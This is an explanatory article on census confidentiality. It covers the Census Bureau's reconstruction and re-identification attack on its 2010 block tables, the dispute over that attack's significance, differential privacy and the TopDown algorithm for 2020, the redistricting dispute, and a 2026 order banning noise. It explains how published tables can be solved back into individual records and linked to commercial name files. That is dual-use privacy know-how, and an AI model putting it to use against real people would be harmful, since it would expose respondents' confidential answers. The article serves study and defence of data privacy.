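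*Understanding Database Reconstruction Attacks on Public Data* (Garfinkel, Abowd and Martindale, 2018) uses an invented block of seven people to show how reconstruction works. In the example, the agency withholds any figure based on fewer than three people and publishes the first three columns of numbers below. An attacker can calculate the last column by multiplying the number of people by their mean age and rounding to a whole number.

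| Group | People | Median age | Mean age | Sum of ages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 7 | 30 | 38 | 266 |
| Female | 4 | 30 | 33.5 | 134 |
| Male | 3 | 30 | 44 | 132 |
| Black | 4 | 51 | 48.5 | 194 |
| White | 3 | 24 | 24 | 72 |
| Married adults | 4 | 51 | 54 | 216 |
| Black and female | 3 | 36 | 36.7 | 110 |

The agency hides the figures for single adults, black males, white males and white females, among others. Everyone in this example is either black or white. Subtraction and the medians are enough to find all seven people:

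1. Three of the four black residents are female, so there is one black male. He is 194 − 110 = 84.
2. Three of the four females are black, so there is one white female. She is 134 − 110 = 24.
3. The other two males are white, and their ages add up to 132 − 84 = 48. The 84-year-old is the oldest male, so the median of 30 must be the age of the older white male. The younger one is 18.
4. The middle black female is 36, and the other two have ages that add up to 110 − 36 = 74. The median for all four black residents, 51, is halfway between the two middle ages. Those are 36 and the age of the oldest black female, so she is 66 and the youngest is 8.
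5. The 8-year-old is too young to be married. The other six ages add up to 258, and the four married adults account for 216 of that, which leaves 42 for the two single adults. Only the 18-year-old and the 24-year-old fit.

No other set of residents produces these figures. The agency hid the rows for black males and white females because each described one person, and those two people were the easiest to find. Garfinkel and colleagues automated the reconstruction by translating the table into 164 logical expressions, which a free program solved in under a tenth of a second on a 2013 laptop.

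Publishing less gives residents only partial protection. If the agency also withholds the rows for females and males, eight different sets of residents fit the remaining figures. But these sets differ only in the sexes of the three white residents, so the attacker can still be certain about the four black residents.

### The Bureau's attack on its own tables

To reconstruct the 2010 Census, Abowd and colleagues used 34 tables. Most give counts by race, Hispanic origin, sex and age for each block. The others give counts by single year of age for census tracts, larger areas of roughly 4,000 people. These tables contain about 5 billion figures that cannot be worked out from one another, a small part of what the Bureau had published.

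Each published figure becomes an equation, because the number of records with the listed characteristics must equal that figure. Abowd and colleagues gave these equations to commercial software that searches for whole-number solutions. For each area, the software stopped at the first list of people it found that reproduced every figure.

Together, two of the block tables give the exact number of males and females in each of 38 age groups, which are single years up to 21 and mostly five-year groups after that. The software therefore only had to work out each person's race, Hispanic origin, and exact age within the group.

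The Bureau could then compare the results with its original, unswapped records. In the first results, which John Abowd, then its chief scientist, announced in 2019, 46% of the reconstructed records matched a real one exactly on block, sex, age, race and Hispanic origin. When the age was allowed to be off by one year, 71% matched. In the later paper, 46.6% matched on all five with exact age, and 91.9% matched when age group was used instead. The second figure is higher because the reconstructed age within a group was often little better than a guess.

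A reconstructed record has no name, so the next step was to link it to one. Between 2009 and 2011, the Bureau had bought files from four companies that listed people's names, addresses, sexes and birth dates. Staff looked for a person in these files with the same block, sex and age as a reconstructed record, then gave that person the record's race and Hispanic origin. They counted the link as confirmed if the person's real census answers agreed with the linked record.

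In the first version of this test, the Bureau linked reconstructed records for 45% of the population to commercial files and confirmed 38% of those links, which covered 17% of the population, or about 52 million people. In the later version, it made 166 million links and confirmed 68 million. The commercial files limited many of these results because only 37% of their records agreed with the census on a person's block, sex and age group. The Bureau therefore also simulated an attacker who had accurate names, addresses and ages for everyone. That attacker made 268 million links, of which 208.5 million were correct.

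### How much of this is chance

Ruggles and Van Riper objected in *The Role of Chance in the Census Bureau Database Reconstruction Experiment* (2021) that the Bureau had not compared its results with guessing. They filled 10,000 simulated blocks with people whose ages and sexes followed the national pattern. They then drew more people at random and found that a block contained someone of the same age and sex 52.6% of the time. Guessing that everyone has the most common race and ethnicity in their block is right for 77.8% of people. Multiplying the two rates gives 40.9%, not far below the Bureau's 46.5%.

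They also pointed out that the Bureau's match rate was about three times as high in large blocks as in small ones, even though reconstruction ought to work best in small blocks. Random matches are more likely in large blocks. In a block of 250 people, a random combination of age and sex has about a 76% chance of matching somebody.

Ruggles and Van Riper's comparison has a flaw, because it lets one real person match any number of invented ones. If a block has one 40-year-old man and the invented list has three, their simulation counts three matches, while the Bureau's method would count one. In blocks with fewer than ten people, the simulation matched age and sex only 2.6% of the time, while the Bureau's first attempt matched all four characteristics just over 20% of the time. They reported this difference themselves, and noted that one set of published tables can easily be rearranged into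 a list of individuals that is almost perfect except for exact age, and that a guess within a five-year age group will be right about one time in five.

Another of Ruggles and Van Riper's arguments has held up less well. In an early Bureau test, swapping half of all households lowered the match rate only from 44.6% to 42.7%, which they took as a sign that most matches were coincidences. In the later paper, however, the share of records that matched on age group was 91% when the Bureau swapped 5% of households and 63% when it swapped half, a larger fall than coincidence alone would produce.

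Abowd and colleagues eventually made their own comparison with guessing, in which the guesser gives everyone the most common race and ethnicity in their block. The comparison supports the critics on the national totals, as the first two rows below show.

| People and attacker's data | Links made by reconstruction | Correct: reconstruction | Correct: guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, commercial files | 166 million | 41.2% | 45.9% |
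| Everyone, accurate files | 268 million | 77.9% | 76.6% |
| Unusual residents, commercial files | 0.6 million | 95.4% | 3.3% |
| Unusual residents, accurate files | 2.4 million | 95.2% | 2.5% |

Guessing did better than reconstruction with the commercial files. Francis argued in *A Note on the Misinterpretation of the US Census Re-identification Attack* that such guessing is not an attack, since the Bureau publishes block figures to show people what a block's population is like. The large national totals therefore can't show that the census breached anyone's confidentiality.

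### People who differ from their neighbours

The last two rows of the table are much harder to explain by chance. Suppose a block has nine white residents and one Asian resident. Someone who guesses that everyone is white will be right about nine of them and wrong about the tenth, and could make the same guess about any one of the nine without that person's census form. A reconstruction that gets all ten right scores only slightly higher, but the tenth person's race could have come only from that person's own answers. Abowd and colleagues call this "leave-one-out" reasoning because it considers what an attacker could have inferred if the person's record had been left out.

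An "unusual resident" in the table is someone whose race or ethnicity is not the most common in their block, who is the only person there of their sex and age group, and whose block's published tables match only one possible set of records. Abowd and colleagues counted 3.4 million such people.

One example is a real block in Jefferson County, Alabama, with 12 black and 4 white residents. Only one set of 16 records fits the published tables, and it includes just one man aged 67 to 69, who is white. Someone who knows that a man of that age lives on the block can look up his race in the reconstructed record, while someone guessing from the block's majority would say he is black.

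The paper abstract's claim of 95% accuracy for 3.4 million people makes the result sound larger than it is. The attacker with accurate files linked 2.4 million of them and was correct for 2.3 million. The other 950,000 or so had no matching record in their block, presumably because swapping had moved them. Swapping therefore protected many people in this group, but most remained exposed.

An attacker's success rate could be lower than 95%, although the paper's figures don't show by how much. Abowd and colleagues used the confidential records to decide who differed from their neighbours. An attacker would have to use the reconstructed records, and swapping may have moved some of the unusual ones from other neighbourhoods.

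### Whether an attacker could know which links are right

In *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack*, Muralidhar (2022) challenged the Bureau's claim that an attacker with accurate files could re-identify 179 million people. Muralidhar showed that a practically infinite number of reconstructions fit the tables, and argued that each would attach different identities to the records. The Bureau had used only one. Muralidhar considered the claim of confirmed re-identification highly suspect without proof that most reconstructions agree.

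Even when a huge number of reconstructions fit the published tables, they can be identical for almost everyone. Suppose 1,000 blocks each have two possible reconstructions that differ only in which of two residents is white and which is black. Together, the blocks have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible reconstructions, a number with 302 digits, but only 2,000 people's records are in doubt.

Abowd and colleagues therefore measured how much the solutions could differ. When they used age groups, they found only one possible solution in 70% of inhabited blocks, home to 97 million people. Across the country, no other solution could differ from theirs in more than 20.1% of records. Anyone can repeat this calculation with the published tables. Muralidhar's point remains valid for exact ages, which the tables often do not determine.

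*A Refreshment Stirred, Not Shaken* (2025) makes clear that a unique solution proves only what was in the *swapped* file. Sánchez and colleagues add that because swapping targeted unique people, a unique reconstructed record is more likely than others to have been swapped. An outsider can't check the reconstructed records against the original census. Abowd and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker would need another source of true answers, such as a small survey, to learn how often the links are right. They also point out that an agency can reveal this rate itself, as the Bureau did by publishing their results.

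A separate exchange concerned an attacker who can't find a unique solution. In *Confidence-Ranked Reconstruction of Census Microdata from Published Statistics*, Dick, Dwork and colleagues (2022) start with a random set of records and adjust it until its totals nearly match the published ones. They repeat this many times and rank each record by how often it appears. They tested the method on artificial records the Bureau had made to resemble the 2010 Census. When they ignored which block people lived in, more than 90% of the top-ranked records were in the data, even when the list was half as long as the number of distinct records. The method did better than guessing from the makeup of the county or state, but worse than guessing from a sample of the same tract, unless the attack also started from that sample.

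Sánchez and colleagues repeated the experiment and found that the top-ranked records were the most common ones. If dozens of people share a record, an attacker can't tell which of them it describes. The rare records, which matter most for re-identification, were hard to distinguish from false ones. The method produced at least four times as many distinct false records as there were distinct records in the real data.

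Dick and colleagues replied that sharing a record does not protect people. If two 46-year-old married men have the same education, race and income, an attacker who finds their shared record learns both incomes without having to tell the men apart. The Social Security table with two beneficiaries in the same payment band has the same weakness. Sánchez and colleagues answered that the inference works only if no other reconstructed record has the same known characteristics and a different income, and that with so many false records this condition would not be met. Dick and colleagues are right about the principle, but they supported it with an example rather than a measurement. For unusual people, the blocks with only one solution are much stronger evidence than the rankings.

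Keller and Abowd argued in *Database reconstruction does compromise confidentiality* (2023) that an attacker can do harm without recovering a whole database, because a few records that are almost certainly right are enough. *Generate-then-Verify* (2025) supports this with a method that proposes records and then checks whether they must be in the data. The method recovered some census households with certainty even where many versions of the block fitted the tables, because those households appeared in every version, as four residents did in all eight solutions of the invented block.

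### Which claims survive

The claim that block tables can be turned back into individual records still stands. Even Ruggles and Van Riper accept it, except for exact ages. The Bureau had in effect published a complete file listing every person's block, which its own microdata rules prohibited.

An attacker with good outside data could use the tables to learn the race and ethnicity of roughly two million people who differed from their neighbours. The attacker would usually be correct, and could learn this only because those people had answered the census. The results do not support the broader claim that the attack exposed a large share of the population, because guessing does equally well on the national totals.

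Researchers disagree about how much harm this could do. Ruggles and Van Riper argue that census answers are not very sensitive and are often available from voter or property records, so nobody would go to the trouble of reconstructing them. Ruggles also expects that an investigator would give up after finding that most of the records were wrong. That is less plausible for records with age groups instead of exact ages, because over 90% of those were right. Abowd and colleagues reply that the same method might reveal a same-sex marriage, an adopted child or more tenants than a lease allows, but their own attack did not attempt to reconstruct households. Keller and Abowd compare the problem to a newly discovered software flaw, which a company should fix before a hacker uses it. They do not report that anyone has actually carried out such an attack.

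### What table-by-table review misses

The problem came from the tables in combination. An earlier version of the Bureau's analysis left out two of the 34 tables, one giving the race of everyone in each block and the other the race of adults. Without them, 65% of blocks had only one solution. Adding them raised the share to 70% and made the records of another 14.3 million people certain. A reviewer looking at either table alone would have seen only counts of people by race, with no sex and no age beyond whether they were adults.

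A reviewer could have measured the risk only by trying to solve all the tables together, as a suppression audit does for hidden business figures. The Bureau did not run this test on its block tables in 2010 because its rules treated tables and microdata as separate products with separate risks. By the time it ran the test, the tables were already public, so withdrawing them could no longer protect the 2010 answers. The Bureau could still change its method for 2020.

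## The 2020 Census and the choice of a mathematical guarantee

After Census Bureau staff reconstructed individual records from the 2010 block tables, the executives who set the Bureau's privacy policy decided in 2017 that the next census needed stronger protection. *Confidentiality Protection in the 2020 US Census of Population and Housing* (Abowd and Hawes, 2023) gives the Bureau's account of the options.

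One option was to withhold figures, but this would have left many areas without the block data that states use to draw voting districts. Another was to swap far more households. The Bureau would then have had to stop publishing exact block populations, partly because there were too few similar households to swap and partly because exact totals help an attacker. An attacker who knows that a block has seven residents can rule out any reconstruction that doesn't have seven records.

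The Bureau chose the third option, *differential privacy*, which uses random noise to limit how much any one person's answers can affect the published results.

### How the guarantee works

Suppose an attacker wants to know whether a neighbour is Asian and already knows the race of everyone else on the block. Three of the others are Asian, so the true count is 3 or 4. The agency adds a random error before publishing the count. The error is zero with probability 1/3, and the probability halves with each step away from zero in either direction.

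| Published count | Probability if the truth is 3 | Probability if the truth is 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/6 | 1/12 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| 4 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| 5 | 1/12 | 1/6 |

In every row, one probability is twice the other, so the attacker's odds can only double or halve, whatever number the agency publishes. An attacker who started at 50:50 can reach at most 2 to 1, or 67% confidence.

Differential privacy extends this limit to everyone in the data and everything the agency publishes. Abowd, Ashmead and colleagues (2022), in *The 2020 Census Disclosure Avoidance System TopDown Algorithm*, give the standard definition. Take any two datasets, x and x′, that differ in one person's record, and any set of possible results, E. A method M satisfies the definition if

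P(M(x) is in E) ≤ e^ε × P(M(x′) is in E)

Here e is about 2.718, and ε (epsilon) is the *privacy loss*. In the example, e^ε is 2, so ε is about 0.69. If ε were zero, the results would not depend on the data. As ε grows, the noise shrinks and the results approach the true figures.

The limit held even though the attacker in the example knew everything about the block except one person's race. With this guarantee, an agency does not need to guess how much an attacker knows, whereas the p% rule requires it to guess how much a rival company knows.

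If the agency publishes the same count again with new noise, the attacker's odds can double a second time, to 4 to 1 (80%), and a third release could take them to 8 to 1 (89%). Because the odds multiply with each release, the epsilons add up, to 0.69 after one release, 1.39 after two and 2.08 after three. This property, called *composition*, lets the agency set a *privacy-loss budget*, a total epsilon that it divides among everything it plans to publish from the data.

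Composition addresses the problem that output checkers cannot solve by comparing each new result with all the old ones. An agency has to keep a running total of ε and stop publishing when the budget runs out. A second property is that further calculations on the published results cannot weaken the protection unless they use the confidential data again.

### The TopDown algorithm

The redistricting file, the first detailed release from the 2020 Census, classifies people by voting age, Hispanic origin, 63 combinations of races and eight types of living quarters, such as households, prisons and student housing. That makes 2,016 counts for each block, or nearly 12 billion nationwide. Most of these counts are zero, because the average block with living quarters had 56 residents.

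The Bureau wrote a program called TopDown to protect this file. It works in stages:

1. It counts people in several ways for the nation and for every state, county, tract, block group and block. Some counts are simple totals and others use all 2,016 combinations. It adds random noise to almost all of them.
2. It finds the set of national figures that best fits the noisy national counts, with no negative numbers, and rounds them to whole numbers.
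3. It does the same for the states, requiring their figures to add up to the national ones.
4. It repeats this for the counties in each state and continues down to the blocks.
5. It produces a file with one artificial record per person, which the Bureau's usual software turns into tables.

Adding noise only to the blocks would be simpler, but the errors would accumulate. In an example from Abowd and colleagues, a typical error of one person in each of 5.9 million blocks produces a typical error of about 2,400 people in the national total. Dividing the same budget equally among the six levels produces a typical error of about 2.4 people at every level.

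The Bureau added no noise to some figures. It kept state populations exact because they determine how many seats each state gets in the House of Representatives. It did the same for the number of housing units in each block and the number and type of occupied institutions such as prisons and nursing homes, because it treats these as public information. The guarantee does not cover these exact figures, and the Bureau leaves them out when it calculates privacy loss.

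The ban on negative numbers came from the Bureau's existing software, which builds tables by counting records and so cannot produce a negative count. The ban itself causes errors. Suppose a neighbourhood has nine blocks, and all 20 of its Hispanic residents live in one of them. The noisy count for that block happens to be 20, and the noisy counts for the other eight are 5, 4, 1, 0, −1, −2, −3 and −4.

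These nine numbers add up to 20, as they should, but replacing the negative numbers with zeros would raise the total to 30. The closest set of non-negative numbers that adds up to 20, measured by the sum of squared differences, is 17, 2, 1 and six zeros. The block with 20 Hispanic residents has lost three of them to blocks that had none, even though its own count had no noise.

The same thing happened when the Bureau ran TopDown on the 2010 Census. Blocks with housing but no residents gained 2.7 people on average, while the median block with 1,000 or more residents lost 26.

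### How the budget was set and raised

Starting in October 2019, the Bureau released a series of demonstration files made by running TopDown on the 2010 answers, so that users could compare the results with the figures they already had. It did not use the 2020 answers to adjust the program, because the settings would then have revealed something about those answers.

In September 2020 the Bureau switched to bell-shaped noise, which produces fewer very large errors. With this kind of noise, no single ε holds with certainty, so the definition adds a small term, δ (delta). The Bureau set δ at one in ten billion and treats it as the maximum chance of exceeding ε. Staff tracked the budget in a related unit, ρ (rho), which also adds up across releases, and converted it to ε with the formula ε = ρ + 2√(ρ × ln(1/δ)).

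| Demonstration file or settings | Total ρ | ε as usually quoted | ε converted from total ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2019 and May 2020 | Not used | 6 | Not applicable |
| September and November 2020, and the stricter April 2021 file | 0.1885 | 4.5 | 4.36 |
| Looser April 2021 file | 1.095 | 12.2 | 11.14 |
| Final redistricting settings, June 2021 | 2.63 | 19.61 | 18.19 |

The quoted values are higher because the Bureau converted the budgets for people and housing separately and then added the results. Of the final ρ, 2.56 was for people and 0.07 for housing.

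The Bureau chose the April 2021 budget to meet an accuracy target. For places and similar areas with at least 500 people, the largest racial or ethnic group's share of the population had to be within five percentage points of the true figure at least 95% of the time. Over about five months, staff searched for the smallest budget that met the target, and arrived at 1.095.

The public then had a month to comment, and the Bureau received 48 detailed responses. Its policy committee met for a total of four and a half hours in early June and more than doubled the budget. With the final settings, TopDown met the target even for places with 200 to 249 people.

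Although the budget was larger, individual blocks received more noise than before. In April, about half the budget for people went to block counts, but in the final settings only 4% did, so the part of ρ spent on blocks fell from about 0.53 to 0.10. The Bureau spent more on states, tracts and block groups instead. This shift improved the figures for neighbourhoods and made it harder to tell which block someone lived in.

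### How accurate the results were

With the final settings, noise changed the total population by an average of less than two people for a county or tract and about five for a block. The Bureau's simulations suggest that ordinary census mistakes, such as missing people or counting them twice, cause an average error of 964 people in a county and 5.4 in a block. The error from noise was therefore trivial by comparison in counties but about as large in blocks. In a block with fewer than ten residents, an average error of 3.3 people is more than a third of the population.

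Official block groups had an average error of 16 people, far more than the larger tracts that contain them. TopDown had replaced the official block groups with its own groupings of blocks to improve accuracy for towns. Any area that did not match these groupings had to be assembled from smaller pieces, each with its own error.

Outsiders had difficulty measuring the effect of the noise because they could not see the true counts. Kenny, McCartan and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Bias and Noise Induced by the U.S. Census Bureau's Privacy Protection*, found a way once the Bureau, which had at first refused, released the noisy counts from before the adjustment. The noise averages zero, so the average gap between the noisy and adjusted counts across many areas shows how much bias the adjustment added.

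They found little bias on average in either TopDown or the old swapping method, and the two had similar errors. Both were less accurate for Hispanic and multiracial people, and both could be far off in places with few residents. Before the adjustment, the counts were too noisy to use without statistical modelling. The adjustment reduced this random error and made the data more usable overall, but it added some systematic error in small areas.

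### The redistricting dispute

The most prominent criticism was *The Impact of the U.S. Census Disclosure Avoidance System on Redistricting*, a working paper by Kenny, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021) that tested the April 2021 files. They used software to draw thousands of possible voting districts and compared the results from the protected data with those from the published 2010 figures.

US courts expect a state's congressional districts to have almost equal populations, and most states aim for a difference of no more than one person. Kenny and colleagues used the looser April file to draw 10,000 maps of Pennsylvania, keeping every district within 0.1% of the average population. When measured with the published 2010 figures, 9,915 of those maps had at least one district outside that limit.

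Kenny and colleagues also found that the errors tended to remove people from racially mixed precincts and add people to precincts where most residents were of one race. Such errors could affect minority representation in a school district in New York State. Of 6,774 maps that had two districts with a Black and Hispanic majority according to the 2010 data, 56% appeared to have only one in the protected data.

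The Bureau's own tests confirmed part of this pattern. Even with the final settings, the most diverse fifth of block groups lost an average of 2.9 people each, while the least diverse fifth gained 1.7. Abowd and colleagues link such errors to the rule that counts cannot be negative. TopDown reduced the errors by estimating each area's total population first, then holding it fixed while estimating the detailed counts. In the most diverse tracts, this cut the average loss from 0.26 people to 0.04.

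Kenny and colleagues repeated their tests on the final settings in August. The largest error they found in an existing congressional district had fallen from 2,164 people to 319. The bias in precincts had roughly halved, but they doubted that any increase in the budget would remove the rest. Precincts often cross the boundaries that TopDown used, so their errors depend on how it divides up the country as well as on ε.

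*Census TopDown* (Cohen, Duchin and colleagues, 2022) was more reassuring about voting rights cases, in which lawyers have to show that racial groups vote differently. It found, mostly from work on Texas, that the usual statistical method for showing this remained usable if analysts gave less weight to small precincts.

Critics also objected to the comparison with 2010 because the Bureau had swapped households before publishing those figures. This objection applies to the findings about race but not to the population totals, since swapping left each block's population exact. The one-person standard for districts was never realistic, given ordinary census errors, but states still have to follow it using the published figures.

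The sharpest exchange was about what counts as a privacy violation. Kenny and colleagues had predicted the race of 5.8 million registered voters in North Carolina from their names and the racial makeup of their blocks. With surnames as the only names used, the predictions were wrong for 15.1% of voters with either the 2010 data or the looser April file. They argued that the Bureau should consider, when weighing benefits and drawbacks, that the noise did not prevent accurate guesses about race.

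A group of computer scientists replied that this was a "common but serious mistake" (Bun and colleagues, 2021, *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation*). Like the leave-one-out comparison in the reconstruction study, differential privacy does not count guesses about a person that would work just as well without that person's answers. Abowd and Hawes illustrate this with a 1950s study that linked smoking to lung cancer. An insurer may use it to charge a higher premium to a smoker born decades later. The study would then harm that smoker financially, but it can't have revealed their data, because they were not in it.

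Bun and colleagues were right about the definition, and Kenny and colleagues had acknowledged that accurate prediction is not necessarily a violation. The two groups still disagreed about whether the extra protection was worth the loss of accuracy.

### Alabama's lawsuit

Alabama sued in March 2021, arguing that the noise would deprive it of the accurate figures it needed to draw districts. The noise did not affect its number of House seats, because state populations remained exact.

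The redistricting research soon became part of the case. Alabama asked to add new material to its expert's report, and the government opposed the request on 3 June in *Defendants' Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Supplement Thomas Bryan's Supplemental Report* (2021). The government quoted Bun and colleagues, who had published their reply the same day, and two other critics, Sam Wang and Ari Goldbloom-Helzner, who urged scepticism at least until the work had passed peer review. A version of the research passed peer review and appeared in *Science Advances* that October as *The use of differential privacy for census data*.

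By then, a panel of three federal judges had refused to stop the Bureau. They ruled in late June that any harm was speculative because the Bureau had not yet published the figures. Alabama dropped the case in September, and the judges never decided whether the law allowed the Bureau to add this kind of noise.

### Why the two sides talked past each other

The computer scientists saw differential privacy as a fix for weaknesses they had studied for nearly twenty years. It also let the Bureau publish its code and settings, which it could not safely do with swapping. Some civil rights advocates also supported it. The Leadership Conference Education Fund (2025), for example, defends it as a "proven statistical technique".

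Many demographers thought the Bureau was damaging good data to prevent a largely theoretical attack. *A Note on the Misinterpretation of the US Census Re-identification Attack* also argues that there was no compelling evidence that the Bureau needed TopDown.

Tribes and local governments had the more practical worry that the figures for their own areas would be wrong. The early design served tribal areas badly because their boundaries rarely follow county lines. The Navajo Nation, for instance, covers parts of many counties in three states, so its population figure would have combined the errors of many smaller pieces. The Bureau responded by splitting each state with tribal areas into a tribal and a non-tribal part, each with its own noisy counts. It also adjusted its groupings of blocks to fit towns better.

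In *Differential Perspectives* (2022), the technology researchers danah boyd and Jayshree Sarathy argued that the hostility arose because many census data users had come to treat the published numbers as exact facts. In every census, the Bureau misses some people and fills in missing answers, and since 1990 it has also added some noise. It had seldom drawn attention to any of this. When it openly discussed noise for 2020, the computer scientists considered this more transparent, but many users thought the Bureau was spoiling figures that had been correct.

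Abowd and Hawes confirm part of this account. They acknowledge that the Bureau had done a poor job of telling users about the noise in earlier censuses, and that users were "justifiably disappointed" with how it consulted them about the new system. But this account does not explain every complaint. Users who complained that mixed precincts were losing people had found a real error, and a better understanding of uncertainty would not have corrected it.

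### What an epsilon of 19.61 still promises

Taken literally, an ε of 19.61 allows an attacker's odds to grow by a factor of about 328 million (e^19.61). An attacker who started with odds of a million to one against a fact could end up with odds of 328 to one in favour. Kenny and colleagues calculated that this final limit was more than 1,000 times higher than the limit for the less strict April file.

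These factors describe the worst and rarest outcomes. A calculation from ρ gives a better idea of what an attacker could expect. Suppose the attacker has all the noisy counts, knows every person's record but one, and thinks two possibilities for that record are equally likely. The noisy counts then behave like a draw from one of two bell curves, and the attacker has to decide which. With ρ at 2.56, the centres of the curves are at most √(2 × 2.56) = 2.26 standard deviations apart, so the attacker's best guess is right at most 87% of the time.

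For some facts the protection is much stronger. If the attacker only needs to know which of two blocks in the same TopDown grouping the person lives in, the counts for larger areas don't help. The part of ρ allocated to blocks is about 0.10, so the curves are only 0.45 standard deviations apart and the attacker is right about 59% of the time, not much better than the 50% expected from guessing.

The Bureau repeated its 2010 attack on a demonstration file from March 2022, again assuming that the attacker had accurate names, addresses and ages, which is much more than a real attacker would know. The test group was people with a unique age and sex in their block whose race or ethnicity was not the most common one there. The share of the attacker's links to these people that were correct was 81% with the original 2010 tables, 33% with heavier swapping and 24% with TopDown. In the Bureau's comparison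 of age groups, errors averaged 256 to 494 people with heavier swapping and 10 to 13 with TopDown. The Bureau ran both tests and chose the settings for both methods, so the size of the difference depends partly on its choices.

The guarantee does not cover the figures published exactly, and the privacy-loss budget of 2.63 covers only the redistricting file. Later tables from the same census add to the total privacy loss. Cohen, Duchin and colleagues described TopDown's overall privacy guarantees as "poorly understood".

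Staff still reviewed the output before publication, comparing the protected file with the confidential answers and looking for surprising errors. They found no reason to reject the file, but Abowd and colleagues acknowledge that this review does not strictly follow the rules of differential privacy, because a decision to reject the file would have depended on the confidential data.

### Who should choose epsilon

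Mathematics can show what a given ε allows, but not how much risk is acceptable. Hart (2026) argues in *Accuracy, Access, and Confidentiality* that Bureau staff had long presented this choice as a technical matter. Hart, who runs a policy organisation called the Data Foundation, made the point at an August 2026 public meeting on the order that has since banned noise from US statistics. Michael Hawes of the Census Bureau, who chaired the meeting, agreed that the balance between accuracy and confidentiality "is inherently a policy decision".

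The criticism is only partly fair. Abowd and colleagues wrote in 2022 that setting the budget was a job for policymakers, and the Bureau's executives did make the final decision. But the budget was expressed in a unit that few people outside the field could interpret, and the executives started from how accurate the data had to be. The Bureau ran TopDown more than 600 times to find settings that met its accuracy targets. It had no comparable target for how confident an attacker could become about someone's race, so the risk to respondents was whatever resulted from meeting the accuracy targets.

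## The 2026 order that banned noise from US statistics

In planning for 2030, the Census Bureau assumed it would use noise again. On 4 June 2026, the Department of Commerce, which oversees the Bureau, ordered it to stop using noise. The order took effect the same day and also covers the Bureau of Economic Analysis, which measures the national economy. It does not apply to statistical agencies in other departments.

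### The order and its first interpretation

The text of Department Administrative Order 216-26, the Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026), ranks three categories of disclosure control:

1. **Coarsening**, such as rounding, grouping or giving ranges, is the preferred method for all products.
2. **Suppression** is a last resort. The agencies may use it only if the law prohibits coarsening, or if coarsening would substantially defeat the product's accuracy or usability.
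3. **Noise infusion**, defined as "modifying a dataset by adding random values, or noise, to certain entries", is off limits for every product.

The order makes accurate and objective information a primary goal, but it sets no target for accuracy and no limit on disclosure risk. It does not change the law, so Title 13 still applies. Before each release, the agency's director must determine with the department's lawyers which laws apply to the product.

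*Federal Policy Will Limit the Public Data Available to NC Communities* (Quinterno, 2026), a guide from North Carolina's state government, illustrates the ban's effect with the example of a census block that has one Asian American household. Before the ban, the Census Bureau could swap that household with one in the next block that was identical except for race, then publish figures for both blocks without changing the town's totals. Now the Bureau has to merge the blocks or withhold the figures. Merging gives a correct count for the combined area, but planners can no longer see how the two blocks differ.

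The order does not mention swapping or differential privacy by name. In a revision of its rules (DS025, dated 31 July), the Disclosure Review Board, which now has 12 members, set out which methods count as noise. Two days later, the Bureau's leaders answered questions about it at a statistics conference in Boston.

Under DS025, swapping counts as noise. Michael Lachanski, a deputy director of the Bureau, told the conference that academics and the Bureau had classified it that way for about 20 years, according to Hart. The ban therefore covers this older method as well as the one the Bureau adopted for 2020.

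Whether staff may use *synthetic data*, meaning artificial values generated by a statistical model, depends on the purpose. They may still use a model to fill in missing answers, estimate figures for small areas or create practice data on which researchers can test their code. They may not use synthetic values as the final protection for a published product, for example by substituting them for sensitive answers in a survey file.

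The Bureau may still use *probabilistic rounding*. If it rounds to multiples of 5, a count of 7 becomes 5 with probability 3/5 and 10 with probability 2/5, so the average result is 7. The executive committee that hears appeals from the board must approve this method separately for each product, and the Bureau may not use it for the 2030 Census. The Bureau may also sample records at random.

Jarosz, Lee and Dick (2026), in *How Will Methodology Restrictions Affect Demographic and Economic Data?*, write that the permitted random methods leave the underlying records intact. That does not fully separate them from the banned methods, because the 2020 system also left the confidential records unchanged and added noise to counts. A clearer difference is that readers who see only multiples of 5 know that the Bureau has rounded the figures and that each is off by at most 4. But if the Bureau randomly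 rounded the same count separately in many tables, readers could average the results to estimate the true number, as in the attack on Australia's query system.

### Who is outside the order

The ban applies to what the Census Bureau officially publishes from confidential data. The Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy*, which its acting director published in August, lists several things the ban does not cover. Outside researchers who work in the Bureau's secure facilities may still use noise in their reports. Bureau employees may also use it in journal articles, working papers and conference presentations if they include a disclaimer that the views are their own.

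A Bureau economist could therefore publish a table with noise in a working paper, but the Bureau could not publish it in an official report, even though the risk to the people in the data would be the same. The exemption makes sense if the order is meant to protect the reputation of official figures, but not if noise is an unacceptable way to treat data. At the time of the conference, the Bureau was still deciding what to do about joint projects between outside researchers and its staff.

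The order is not retroactive either. Figures from the 2020 Census remain available, and the Bureau can keep using internal files that already contain noise if it adds no more. That lets it continue its annual population estimates, which start from the 2020 counts.

### Accuracy and public trust

The order gives no explicit reason for banning noise. In its August explanation, the Bureau cited concerns that noise had made statistics less accurate and less trustworthy. George Cook, the acting director, told the Boston audience that the order meant the Bureau would "disseminate more or less what it's collected". Officials also said that noise was hard to explain to users, whereas people can see when an agency has grouped or withheld figures. They said the White House budget office, which coordinates federal statistics, had repeatedly raised concerns.

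Jarosz and colleagues, who oppose the order, say the officials offered anecdotes but no solid research to support this. The Under Secretary for Economic Affairs, who knew the department's motives best, could not attend, so the Bureau's leaders were giving their own interpretation.

The argument about visibility is strongest against the Bureau's older, secret methods, such as the one that distorted the ages of people over 65 in its public files. It is weaker against the 2020 system, because the Bureau published that system's code and settings. Users could calculate how large the errors were likely to be, though not how wrong a particular figure was.

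The accuracy argument also depends on the size of the area. In the Bureau's tests of the 2020 system, the error that noise added to county totals was trivial compared with ordinary census mistakes, so removing the noise would hardly improve those totals. Noise mattered much more in individual blocks, but detailed block figures are among the most likely to disappear under coarsening and suppression.

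### The objections

*Explaining Department Administrative Order "Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products" (DAO 216-26)* (2026), from APDU, an association of public data users, predicts less privacy, less usable data or both. Small places could lose the most. Quinterno notes that 59% of North Carolina's incorporated municipalities have 2,500 or fewer residents. Without detailed population figures, local officials cannot calculate statistics such as cancer rates or see where homes are empty.

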